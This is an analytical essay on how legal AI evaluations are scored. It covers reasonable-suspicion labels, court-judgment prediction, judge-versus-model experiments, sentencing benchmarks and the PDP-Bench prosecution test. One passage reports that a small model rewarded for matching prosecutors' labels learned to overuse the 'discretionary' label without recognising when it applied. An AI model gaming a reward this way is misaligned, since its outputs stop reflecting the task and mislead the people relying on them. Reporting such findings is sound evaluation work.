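The same test shows that a high score on separate points may be a poor guide to the quality of a whole piece of work. The leading system, Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4 per cent of the criteria but scored only 20.8 per cent when an answer had to meet every criterion and contain no serious invention. If a task had 27 independent criteria and a model met each one 94.4 per cent of the time, it would meet them all only 21 per cent of the time. LegalBench also marks each step separately, so a model that scores 88 per cent there could still fail often on longer work.

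### Reasonable suspicion as a label

LegalBench avoids questions on which lawyers may reasonably differ. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi built a test from one such question, whether police had reasonable suspicion to stop a pedestrian. American police may make such a stop only if they have reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that the officer can state. A legal settlement in one large city led the plaintiffs' attorneys to review officers' written accounts of their stops. The attorneys labelled 41,332 stops, chosen at random from about a million between 2012 and 2023, as having or lacking reasonable suspicion. An attorney labelled one stop unlawful after the officer wrote little more than that a man was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school. In a stop that an attorney labelled lawful, the officer described men who had blocked a shop doorway for a long time.

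Abrams and Choi fine-tuned two language models, training them further on 80 per cent of the labelled stops, and kept 10 per cent for the final test. They also tested GPT-5.2, which had detailed instructions but no fine-tuning, and a law student who had received instructions and several rounds of feedback.

| | Accuracy | Largest share of stops labelled with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | 90.1% | 85.0% |
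| Fine-tuned Llama 3.2 | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 83.4% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 81.5% | 17.0% |
| Always "lawful" | 80.3% | – |
| Law student | 77.0% | 41.9% |

The attorneys found 80.3 per cent of stops lawful, so GPT-5.2 was only slightly more accurate than a program that always answered "lawful", and the student was less accurate. For frisks, which require a reasonable belief that the person is armed, the best model was 80.8 per cent accurate, and the attorneys found 73.6 per cent lawful.

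The last column of the table comes from ranking stops by how far the model's probability was from 50 per cent. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was 98.7 per cent accurate on the half it was most confident about, and 95 per cent accurate on the top 85 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 90.1 per cent, so it must have been right on only about 62 per cent of the remaining stops. A city could let the model label the stops it is confident about and send the others to lawyers.

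Those others seem to be hard for lawyers too. The city's own attorney separately labelled 1,311 of the stops and agreed with the plaintiffs' attorneys on 87.0 per cent. In the eighth of these stops where the model was least confident, the two sides agreed 65.4 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent in the eighth where it was most confident. The model's confidence therefore helps predict where lawyers disagree, even though each stop in its training data had only one label.

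Abrams and Choi suggest that the model may be close to the limit set by disagreement between experts, since it matched the plaintiffs' attorneys more often than the city's attorney did. The two sides had opposing interests, as Abrams and Choi acknowledge, so neutral lawyers might agree more often than 87.0 per cent of the time. In any case, as in the perfume example, a model can score higher than the rate at which two experts agree. Abrams and Choi made a similar suggestion in an earlier version of the paper, when the best model was at 87.9 per cent, and a different model then scored two points higher.

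It would be more relevant to know how often two of the plaintiffs' attorneys agree, but they gave each stop only one label. Without that figure, the 90.1 per cent could understate or overstate the model's legal accuracy. Suppose the attorneys mislabel 5 per cent of stops because they are tired. A model trained on about 33,000 labels would learn their usual view rather than their slips, so it would score only 95 per cent even if it were always right. If instead the attorneys all rejected a kind of suspicion that courts accept, the model would learn to reject it too, and its resulting mistakes would be counted as correct answers.

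GPT-5.2's low score is ambiguous for the same reason. Abrams and Choi take it as evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model specialist knowledge of criminal law, but it may also teach the model where these particular attorneys draw the line. *LAWMA* (2025) found a similar gap in the coding of American court opinions, with a small fine-tuned model scoring 81.9 per cent to GPT-4's 62.0. The few hundred examples that were usually enough for high accuracy could easily teach a model how coders use their categories, though they are not much material for learning law.

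A model that learns one group's judgement can still be useful. Abrams and Choi applied theirs to all 1,010,099 stops and estimated that stops of Black non-Hispanic men were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be unlawful than stops of white non-Hispanic men. They found no sign that the model's errors varied with the suspect's race or sex, which supports treating the figure as an estimate of what the attorneys would have found if they had read every account. That check would not detect bias in the attorneys' labels or in how officers described the stops.

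Researchers could compare the model's answers with those of the city's attorney on the stops that both sides labelled. If the model matches the plaintiffs' attorneys on 90.1 per cent of those stops, it could match the city's attorney on anywhere from 77 to 97 per cent. A result near 77 per cent would suggest that the model had learned the plaintiffs' reading of reasonable suspicion. Researchers could also train a second model on the city's labels and ask neutral lawyers to decide the stops on which the two models disagree.

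## Are judges' decisions a good answer key?

The attorneys who labelled police stops had to read each account and decide how to label it. Courts have already decided millions of cases, so a researcher can build an answer key from published judgments without hiring a lawyer. Researchers call this task legal judgment prediction. A program receives a description of a case and predicts the decision, and the evaluator counts how often the prediction matches the court's decision.

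Aletras and colleagues published the best-known early result in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). They trained a simple classifier on the words and phrases in 584 judgments, half of which had found a violation. It predicted the outcome correctly 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The passages describing the circumstances of the case were the most useful for prediction. Aletras and colleagues thought this fitted the view that judges respond mainly to facts.

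### Facts written after the decision

Medvedeva and McBride, in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023), object that the "facts" in this kind of research often come from the judgment itself, which the court wrote after deciding the case or while deciding it. In the perfume case, a judge who found the search unlawful might write that the guard "mentioned only that the woman looked nervous", while one who found it lawful might write that the officer "acted promptly on a report from shop security". Both descriptions are true, and a program could infer the result from either without knowing any law. A real forecast has to use documents that existed before the decision.

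The problem is worse if the model also sees the court's reasoning, which may give the result away. But showing it only the facts does not fully solve the problem. For *AnnoCaseLaw* (Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues, 2025), law students marked up 471 American negligence opinions, separating the facts and the history of the case from the court's reasoning. They marked facts wherever they appeared, including inside the reasoning, and included facts the court had merely accepted or assumed to be true. A model given only those passages would still be reading the court's version of events.

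Removing the reasoning automatically would not be reliable either. In a 2026 version of the benchmark, Franzone and colleagues asked language models to pick out the sentences in which the court applied the law to the facts. The leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, found about 75 per cent of what the students had marked. If the students' marking is right, using these models to strip out the reasoning would leave about a quarter of it in. Only one student marked each opinion, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed.

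Another solution is to use documents the parties filed. *ClassActionPrediction* (2022) collected 10,800 American class action complaints, which plaintiffs write at the start of a lawsuit, and labelled each by whether the plaintiffs won. On a random subset, a small language model predicted the outcomes more accurately than human experts, and with better calibration. This is a fairer test of forecasting because no judge had influenced the text. But a complaint contains only the plaintiffs' account, and a program can learn which kinds of claim or law firms tend to win without assessing whether a claim is sound.

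### Which disputes reach a judge

Most civil disputes settle, so there is no judgment to compare a model's answer with. Many criminal cases also end before trial. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein argued that the disputes that do reach judgment are unusually close. If both sides expect the same result, they can save legal fees by settling on roughly those terms. They go to court when they disagree about who will win.

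Testing a model only on cases that reach a judge can make it look worse than it would be on ordinary disputes if clear disputes settle more often than close ones. Suppose a model predicts the right result in 95 per cent of clear disputes and 60 per cent of close ones, and an office handles 80 clear disputes and 20 close ones. The model's accuracy across all 100 would be 88 per cent. If 70 of the clear disputes and 5 of the close ones settle, leaving 10 clear cases and 15 close ones, its accuracy on the remaining cases is only 74 per cent. Appeal court opinions go through a second selection, because they cover only decisions that somebody thought were worth challenging.

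The scores are also weak evidence of how well a model would answer questions from most of a lawyer's clients, whose problems are too clear to litigate. A researcher can't correct for this selection just by collecting more judgments, since the extra cases will have been selected in the same way.

### What a match with the court is worth

Even a model that accurately forecast decisions from the parties' own documents might fail on a new kind of case. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even an accurate prediction of what a good judge would decide would only be the product of correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and he gives this as a reason not to have AI judges. For an evaluator, a high score shows that those correlations hold for cases like the ones in the test.

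Judges' decisions may also contain prejudices that a good forecaster would learn. If a court gives longer sentences to men than to women for the same conduct, an accurate model will predict longer sentences for men. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a test of fairness in models that decide legal cases, found more bias in models whose predictions were more accurate. This correlation across models doesn't establish that accuracy caused the bias, but evaluators shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also fairer.

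Whether a model should match judges therefore depends partly on what influences judges' decisions. Two pairs of experiments tested this by giving many judges the same invented or altered case, then giving it to language models.

### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. The appeal was a slightly altered real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the briefs concentrated on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether an earlier decision, or precedent, supported the lower court's ruling, and whether the file made the defendant look sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. Each judge saw one of the four possible combinations.

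In this 2×2 design, the researchers measure the effect of sympathy by comparing all the judges who saw the sympathetic defendant with all those who saw the unsympathetic one. Precedent favours each side equally often in both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. They use the same decisions to measure the effect of precedent, comparing the judges for whom it favoured one side with those for whom it favoured the other.

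The judges responded to the defendant's character, and precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same materials to GPT-4o, then a leading model, and compared it with 31 of the judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and showed no clear response to how sympathetic the defendant was. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success.

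They say the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. The sympathy result supports this, since a defendant's likeability should not decide a point of law. The precedent result is weaker support, because Spamann and Kloehn deliberately used a weak precedent. A good judge might give it little weight, so a model that always follows it might be giving it too much. The experiment shows what changed people's decisions, but it has no answer key for how much a weak precedent should count.

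The experiment also included few judges. With about 16 on each side of a comparison, a difference of up to about 35 percentage points falls within the usual margin of error, so precedent might have affected the judges' decisions a fair amount without producing a detectable difference.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment does have an answer key. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges an invented lawsuit over a car accident connected with the US states of Kansas and Nebraska. Only one state's law capped the damages. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied, and the correct answer depended on where the court was.

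A court in Wyoming had to apply a rule that selected the law of the state where the accident happened, while a court in South Dakota had to apply a standard that selected the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in the other, and on a straightforward reading the standard pointed to the state where they lived. The researchers created eight versions of the file by varying the court, the two states' roles and which party was more sympathetic.

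Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with language models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally prescribed result every time, though some other models did not. The judges reached it 52 per cent of the time. An evaluator using these judges' decisions as the answer key would have scored GPT-5 at 52 per cent.

GPT-5's perfect record covers eight versions of a single file. Running the model many more times shows how consistently it handles that file, but not how it would handle another. Klerman and Spamann's paper was also public before GPT-5's release, so the model's training data may have included an account of the experiment.

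A judge who chose between the two states by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so a score of 52 per cent could be the result of guessing. But completely consistent judges could also score 50 per cent, and the table shows two ways this could happen.

| Court and place of accident | Prescribed result | Result if a judge always uses the law of the place of the accident | Result if a judge always awards full damages |
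|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in the state with a cap | Capped | Correct | Wrong |
| Wyoming, accident in the state without a cap | Full | Correct | Correct |
| South Dakota, accident in the state with a cap | Full | Wrong | Correct |
| South Dakota, accident in the state without a cap | Capped | Wrong | Wrong |

The judges' decisions showed signs of both habits. In a summary for a law blog, posted by Lutzi (2023), the researchers wrote that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to use the law of the place of the accident. An early draft, Klerman and Spamann (2021), reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

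It is less clear how much more often the judges followed the rule than the standard. EBSCO's summary of the published article gives about 77 per cent for the rule and under 50 per cent for the standard. If the two groups were equal in size and the overall figure was 52 per cent, the figure for the standard would have to be about 27 per cent. A 50-point gap between groups of about 30 judges would easily be statistically significant, but Posner and Saran say the gap was not. The 77 per cent was probably counted in a different way. Klerman and Spamann claimed "stronger evidence" in the draft that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but reported "at best weak evidence" of this in the published abstract.

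### Were the judges mistaken?

Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in defining an error as any departure from the law. They add that a departure need not be lawless, because when the law is a standard, a judge may be using the discretion it allows to reach a result that differs from the obvious reading.

The Wyoming cases are the best evidence that judges made mistakes. The rule there leaves nothing to weigh once the judge knows where the accident happened, yet a substantial minority of judges did not follow it. Some judges got facts or law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Many federal judges also leave the technical work of choosing between two states' laws to their clerks, and the judges in the experiment had no clerks.

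In South Dakota, applying the law of the place of the accident could be a mistake too, since a judge who learned the older rule at law school might use it from habit. But it could be a defensible use of the standard. The Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, the source of the "most significant relationship" test, starts from the law of the place of injury in personal injury cases and moves to another state's law only if that state has a more significant relationship to the issue. A judge who thought the parties' home state did not meet this condition would have applied the standard and still reached the result the researchers counted as an error.

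If the judges had been using discretion, their departures should have been more common under the standard than under the rule. They were, but the difference may be due to chance. The departures should also have depended on the circumstances of the case, but the researchers found no effect of making one party more sympathetic. This is some evidence that judges were not bending the law to do justice between these two parties. However, with about 30 judges in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 20 points.

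The tendency to favour full compensation doesn't fit either explanation well. Careless mistakes should help plaintiffs and defendants about equally, but the judges leaned towards plaintiffs. They did so under both the standard, which gave them a choice, and the rule, which did not. Klerman (2023), in *Bias in Choice of Law*, also found some evidence of a lean towards plaintiffs in real vehicle accident cases, in both federal and state courts. Some judges may simply have thought the cap unjust and avoided it. In Wyoming, that would be a decision not to follow the law, rather than a misunderstanding or a use of discretion that the law allows.

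The "error" label is therefore more reliable for the Wyoming half of the experiment than for the South Dakota half. Under the Wyoming rule, GPT-5's answers were correct and many of the judges' were not, whatever their motives. Under the South Dakota standard, GPT-5 gave the textbook answer every time, but that may not have been the only right answer. Written reasons could help distinguish the judges who weighed the two states' connections from those who overlooked the standard.

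Judges may follow the law more closely in real cases than they did in Klerman and Spamann's experiment, where nobody could appeal a decision and no newspaper would report it. The judgments in a prediction dataset come from courts whose decisions could be appealed and reported.

### Is departing from the rule a strength?

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o probably did less well than the judges, because it decided like the students, and few people think that students are better judges than professionals. They also write in the first paper, as quoted by Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Judges can depart from a rule when following it would have a bad result.

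The comparison with students is a weak argument because judges may be better than students overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's likeability. The argument is also circular, since it uses the judges' decisions as the standard for deciding whether a difference from them is a fault.

The argument about bad results is better, but it needs an example. One might be a damages cap that leaves a badly injured person without enough money for care. Sympathy for a war crimes defendant is harder to defend, because the experimenters had chosen characteristics with no bearing on the legal issue. Judges who are free to depart from the law may do so for good or bad reasons, and we cannot tell which from their decisions alone.

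Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and justice more directly. In six experiments, they gave short case descriptions to laypeople, to legal professionals including judges, and to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

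A model's formalism may therefore depend a good deal on its instructions. The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves, but they were still much more rigid than the people. This matters to evaluators who use court decisions as an answer key, because a model may answer "how would the court decide?" differently from "how should this case be decided?" Court decisions are a fair test only of answers to the first question.

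Giving the models precedents had little effect in these experiments, although precedent had strongly influenced GPT-4o in the war crimes case. The results may differ because a written rule had already settled the answer in Katz and Zamir's cases. All three models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### The average of 123 judges

Sentencing has no equivalent of the Wyoming rule. The law usually sets a range and the judge picks a sentence within it, so researchers have looked to judges' combined opinions for an answer key. For *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon asked 123 retired judges to sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, involving rape and violence. They gave the same cases to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, using several kinds of prompt. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'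 and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own were.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They call the judges' average sentence a conservative benchmark and argue that a model that beats the judges on it is closer to any plausible correct answer. This doesn't follow. If five judges give sentences of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 years, the average is 6 years, and the judges are 1.2 years away from it on average. A model that always outputs 5 years is 1 year away, so it beats the judges on this benchmark. But if the correct sentence is 7 years, the model is off by 2 years and the judges by 1.4 on average.

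| Correct sentence | Judges' average error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.0 years | 1 year |
| 6 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 8 years | 2.0 years | 3 years |

If the correct sentence is 8 years, the model is worse than the average judge. The researchers' argument would hold for a model that gave exactly 6 years, the judges' average. That average can't be further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average, because when some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, their errors partly cancel. A model that is only near the average can do worse than the judges, because its answer may be further from the correct sentence than the average is.

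The example also separates two kinds of error. For any group of sentences,

average squared error = variance + (average sentence − correct sentence)²

Variance measures how far the sentences spread around their own average. If the correct sentence is 8 years, the judges' average squared error is 6, which is their variance of 2 plus 4 for the squared distance between their average and the correct sentence. The model has no variance, but its squared error is 9. Perry and colleagues' finding that models vary less is good evidence about variance, but not about how far the average is from the correct sentence. It would also be surprising if repeated answers from a few models varied as much as single answers from 123 people. A closer comparison would be with one judge who sentenced the same case twice.

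Averaging over 123 judges gives a precise estimate of what such judges think, with a standard error about an eleventh of the standard deviation between judges. But if retired judges as a group are too lenient or too harsh in rape cases, the average will be too, and asking another thousand of them would not correct it.

Whether the average of the judges' sentences can be correct depends on why they disagree. If they all have the same aims but misjudge the seriousness of the offence in different directions, averaging removes some of the error. If they have different aims, the average may be a sentence that none of them would defend. Suppose five judges give 2 years because they think the offender can reform, and five give 10 because they think the offence demands a long punishment. The average, 6 years, is too long for the first group and too short for the second. The benchmark would still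 score a model that outputs 6 years as perfectly accurate, and each of the ten judges as 4 years off.

A fixed sentence of six years still has some merit as a policy, because two offenders who did the same thing would get the same sentence from any judge. This argument from equal treatment would support any fixed sentence that the judges could accept as a compromise. If Dworkin is right that a judge has no duty to prefer one figure to another within a statutory range, a sentence of three years is not a mistake merely because most judges would give four.

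Comparisons with real sentences face the same problem. *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, found that models' sentences correlated strongly with those that courts had imposed, and were similar in severity. A strong correlation is fairly easy to achieve when the cases differ widely in seriousness, because anyone who knows that courts punish robbery more severely than shoplifting will put most of them in roughly the right order. It is harder for a model to distinguish two robberies that a court treated differently, and a test of this must also establish whether the court had a good reason for the difference.

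In *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, another pilot study, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini agreed with human decisions in 56 to 68 per cent of 150 parole cases. The study calls the models' consistent lean towards rehabilitation a bias, which assumes that the human decisions were correct. The models may have been too ready to release prisoners, or the human decision-makers may have been too reluctant. Later reoffending could provide some evidence, but only for the prisoners who were released, and it would not settle how much risk to the public is worth taking for a prisoner's freedom.

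## Can charging decisions be scored?

A test built from court judgments leaves out every case that a prosecutor dropped. The omission is large in China, where courts have acquitted fewer than one in a thousand defendants in public prosecutions since 2010, according to Lu and colleagues. They therefore built their test, PDP-Bench, from prosecutors' pretrial decisions.

### Three questions in one decision

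A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone must consider whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the conduct is a crime and whether a prosecution is worthwhile. Each question needs its own reference standard.

| Question | In the perfume case | Suitable reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence sufficient? | Can the prosecutor use the perfume, and does anything else prove a theft? | The legal threshold of proof, as applied by several experts to the same file |
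| Is the conduct a crime? | Is it theft to leave a shop with an unpaid-for bottle? | The legal rule |
| Is a prosecution worthwhile? | Should the state prosecute a first offender over $60? | The office's written policy, or the range of prosecutors' views |

Lu and colleagues describe a mistake that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model they tested, made on each question. The clearest, which a lawyer can check against the statutes, is about whether the conduct was a crime. A village officer had falsified records to obtain 47,550 yuan in land compensation. Gemini treated him as a state functionary, for whom the threshold for corruption is 30,000 yuan. But his work fell under a different provision, with a threshold of 60,000 yuan, so he had committed no crime.

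Lawyers have more room to disagree about whether evidence is sufficient. In one case, a livestock official certified his nephew's sheep farm for a 100,000 yuan subsidy that it did not qualify for. Prosecutors dropped the case because they could not prove that the official, who had never held the money, meant to take it. Gemini concluded from the same evidence that he did mean to take it. The law sets how strong the proof must be, but two careful lawyers could disagree about whether this evidence is strong enough, so a panel's judgment is a better reference standard here than one prosecutor's decision.

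In the third case, a driver caused a fatal accident, surrendered to the police, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Prosecutors decided that these facts justified waiving punishment altogether. Gemini also identified the surrender, but it treated the mitigating facts only as reasons for a lighter sentence and recommended prosecution, as another prosecutor might well have done.

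American prosecutors' offices differ openly on whether to prosecute minor crimes. Some send many offenders to treatment or other programmes, while others charge every case that is legally sound. An evaluator could score a model against the policy of the office that will use the model, as long as the policy is specific enough to determine the charging decision.

A prosecutor must also choose which crime to charge. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* (2026), an essay co-written by a former trial attorney, describes a New Mexico case in which someone in a car fired shots near a sheriff's deputy. The deputy's camera recorded the shots but not the shooter, and no bullet hit the deputy's car. Attempted murder required proof of intent to kill, which New Mexico courts will not presume from the firing of a gun. The prosecutor instead charged aggravated assault on a peace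 officer, which carried a comparable sentence and did not require that proof. A model that chose attempted murder would get full marks if the answer key recorded only "charged".

### Seven models and one constant answer

PDP-Bench contains 4,630 decisions from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 criminal charges and every province-level region of mainland China. The model receives information about the suspect, the procedure and the facts, then chooses one of the four outcomes described earlier. Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence concerns the strength of the evidence, and discretionary non-prosecution concerns whether punishment is worthwhile. Statutory non-prosecution mostly concerns whether there was a crime, but it also covers legal bars such as an expired time limit.

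The table gives the scores of all seven models, with F1 for each outcome in the last four columns. The first row is an estimate for a program that always answers "prosecute". Judging by the detailed results for one small model, about 86 or 87 per cent of the cases ended in prosecution.

| | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Prosecution | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
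| Always "prosecute" | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
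| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

A program that always chose prosecution, without reading the file, would match both the best score for prosecution, 0.93, and the best micro-F1. It would score zero in the other three columns, so the evidence that models can distinguish between cases comes from those columns. Gemini identified cases with insufficient evidence fairly well and did much worse on discretionary ones.

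Lu and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to recognise discretionary cases by rewarding it whenever its label matched the prosecutor's. When discretionary cases made up 55 per cent of the training material, the model found 95 per cent of them in the test, up from 16 per cent. But only 14 per cent of the cases it labelled discretionary were discretionary, down from 37 per cent. The model had learned to use the label more often without learning to recognise when it applied. Training on an answer key for discretionary decisions carries this risk because the reward depends only on the label and not on the reasons for it.

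### Published cases and edited facts

Lu and colleagues kept the four outcomes in the proportions they found because they argue that test data should resemble the cases a model would be used on. But they acknowledge that Chinese authorities publish non-prosecution decisions far less often than prosecutions. The test therefore reflects the proportions among published decisions, and a working prosecutor would see a larger share of cases end without charges.

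F1 depends on how common an outcome is, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a model correctly drops 60 per cent of the cases that prosecutors dropped and wrongly drops 8 per cent of those they charged. If prosecutors dropped 13 per cent of the cases, the model's F1 for "drop" is 0.56. If they dropped 30 per cent, it is 0.67, because there are fewer charged cases for the model to drop by mistake. The published decisions may be unusual in ways other than the share dropped, for example if offices tend to publish the ones that are easiest to defend.

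The second weakness is in the facts. Some documents gave too few facts to support the decision, so two legal experts made what Lu and colleagues call "minimally necessary additions". The experts already knew the decision, so even a true addition, such as that the cameras were off in the perfume case, could point the model towards the recorded answer. The unedited descriptions come from the document that announced the decision, so they have the same weakness as facts taken from court judgments.

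The experts also removed phrases that gave the answer away, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient, which should have made the test harder. Lu and colleagues say that only a small fraction of the documents described the facts too briefly. Separate scores for edited and unedited documents would show whether the additions helped the models.

The PDP-Bench paper concludes that prosecutors' decisions are harder to predict than court outcomes. It bases this on the same models doing better on CAIL2018, an older test in which they had to name the charge. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 was 0.68 on that test and 0.54 on PDP-Bench. The comparison is loose, since the two tests have different labels in different proportions. CAIL2018 also takes its facts from court judgments, and COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)* warns that these may not represent the facts as they stood before the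 judgment.

### Why the same model has different scores

The experiments on prompts and reasoning time used a different sample from the main results, with 25 cases of each outcome instead of the natural proportions. Three-quarters of these 100 cases ended without prosecution. On this sample, the model in the example above would have an F1 of 0.74 for "drop", even with no change in its behaviour.

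Gemini's scores changed in the same way. With its ordinary prompt, it scored 0.58 on discretionary cases in the full sample and 0.66 in the balanced one. With a worked example in the prompt, it scored 0.72 in the balanced sample, a gain of 0.06 or 0.07. Comparing 0.72 with the full-sample score of 0.58 would overstate the gain as 0.14. The example Lu and colleagues print is a discretionary non-prosecution for riding a motorcycle while drunk, so it may also have encouraged the model to choose that label.

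Balancing the sample changes which cases appear hardest for models. Gemini scored 0.85 on statutory non-prosecution in the balanced sample but only 0.56 in the full sample, which suggests that the rarity of these cases explains much of its low score. In the full sample it did slightly worse on statutory cases than on discretionary ones, but in the balanced sample discretionary cases were clearly its weakest category.

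More reasoning time had uneven effects. When GPT-5.4 went from no added reasoning to a medium amount, its score rose from 0.66 to 0.77 on insufficient evidence and from 0.54 to 0.78 on statutory non-prosecution, but fell from 0.45 to 0.38 on discretionary cases. DeepSeek's score on discretionary cases rose from 0.63 to 0.67 with more reasoning, so GPT-5.4's results don't show that reasoning helps only with law and evidence, not with values. Lu and colleagues ran each model eight times, but always on the same 25 cases per outcome. If a model finds 60 per cent of them, the margin of error from the choice of cases alone is about 19 points either way.

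### Planting a flaw in the file

An evaluator can learn something about a model's charging advice without knowing which decision was right. In a planted-flaw test, the evaluator adds a legal defect to a case file and checks whether the advice changes as it should. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) used this method to test GPT-3.5 Turbo as a prosecutor's assistant.

The study started with 20 real American police reports of shoplifting and drug offences and added a flaw to a copy of each. Eight copies received a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency. Four received a moderate one, which might create reasonable doubt about part of the case. The other eight received a severe one, such as an unconstitutional search or a fact showing that the suspect had not committed the crime.

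Pulvino and colleagues gave the model each of the 40 versions with 30 different suspects' names, half typical of Black men and half of white men. They submitted each combination 30 times under each of four prompts, which produced about 144,000 memos. Two prompts came from a prosecutor and two from a defence lawyer, with a short and a detailed version for each. With every memo, the model scored how strongly it recommended charges on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 favoured charging.

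Race had no clear effect on the scores. The planted flaws lowered the scores less than one would hope. The table, calculated from the paper's regression, shows how much each kind of flaw lowered the average score.

| Flaw | Detailed prompt, defence | Detailed prompt, prosecutor | Short prompt, defence | Short prompt, prosecutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Moderate | 5.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
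| Severe | 35.2 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 27.7 |

Minor flaws were designed to leave the main evidence intact, so their small effect on the score is reasonable. Lawyers might reasonably disagree about how far a moderate flaw should lower it. The severe flaws are the best test. In one altered report, police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, then searched him and found crack cocaine. A court would probably exclude the drugs, much as it would exclude the perfume after an unlawful search. The model recommended prosecution and cited the "seriousness of the offense".

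The memos can also help show whether the model missed a flaw or noticed it but gave it too little weight. When a memo mentioned a legal problem, the model still recommended prosecution 36 per cent of the time. That figure is rough because Pulvino and colleagues detected legal problems by searching for words such as "weak", "footage" and "accused", which can appear in a memo that raises no legal problem.

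Pulvino and colleagues conclude that the model favoured prosecution by default, even when it was helping the defence. The defence prompts are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because they asked what the defence lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, and a good forecast would be the same whoever asked. The short prompts used a 0–10 scale, so the difference between short and detailed prompts may come partly from the scale.

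GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these figures no longer indicate how much current models favour prosecution, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a newer model. The PDP-Bench results give some reason to doubt that the lean has persisted in the same form. Gemini's F1 for prosecution was slightly below that of the constant program, so it must have failed to recommend prosecution in a fair number of cases that prosecutors had charged. Its three published mistakes all leaned towards prosecution, but Lu and colleagues chose them from cases that prosecutors had dropped.

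The design is still useful. For the perfume case, an evaluator could write one file in which the officer watches the woman put the bottle in her bag, and another in which he gives no reason for searching her. The model should find the evidence sufficient in the first file and insufficient in the second. A model that always recommended dropping the case would get the flawed file right, so the evaluator has to report both results. The evaluator should also count how often the recommendation reverses, because an average fall of 35 points could mean that the scores for half the memos fell by 70 and the rest did not change.

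The estimate for moderate flaws is based on only four police reports. A better test would use more files and cover the kinds of defect that a prosecutor's office encounters, since a model that catches unlawful searches could still miss an expired time limit.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Later outcomes may help score charging advice, but only when the prosecutor pursues the case. If a model recommends charges and the defendant is convicted, the evidence was presumably sufficient. If the prosecutor drops the case, there is no trial, and nobody learns whether a jury would have convicted.

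Suppose prosecutors charge 80 of 100 suspects and convict 72, a rate of 90 per cent. A model recommends charging 85 of the same 100. Prosecutors charged 75 of those 85 and convicted 69, but dropped the other 10. The model's conviction rate would be 81 per cent if none of those 10 would have been convicted, and 93 per cent if all of them would have been. The model could therefore be worse or better than the prosecutors at choosing cases that can be proved, and more files of the same kind would not settle the question.

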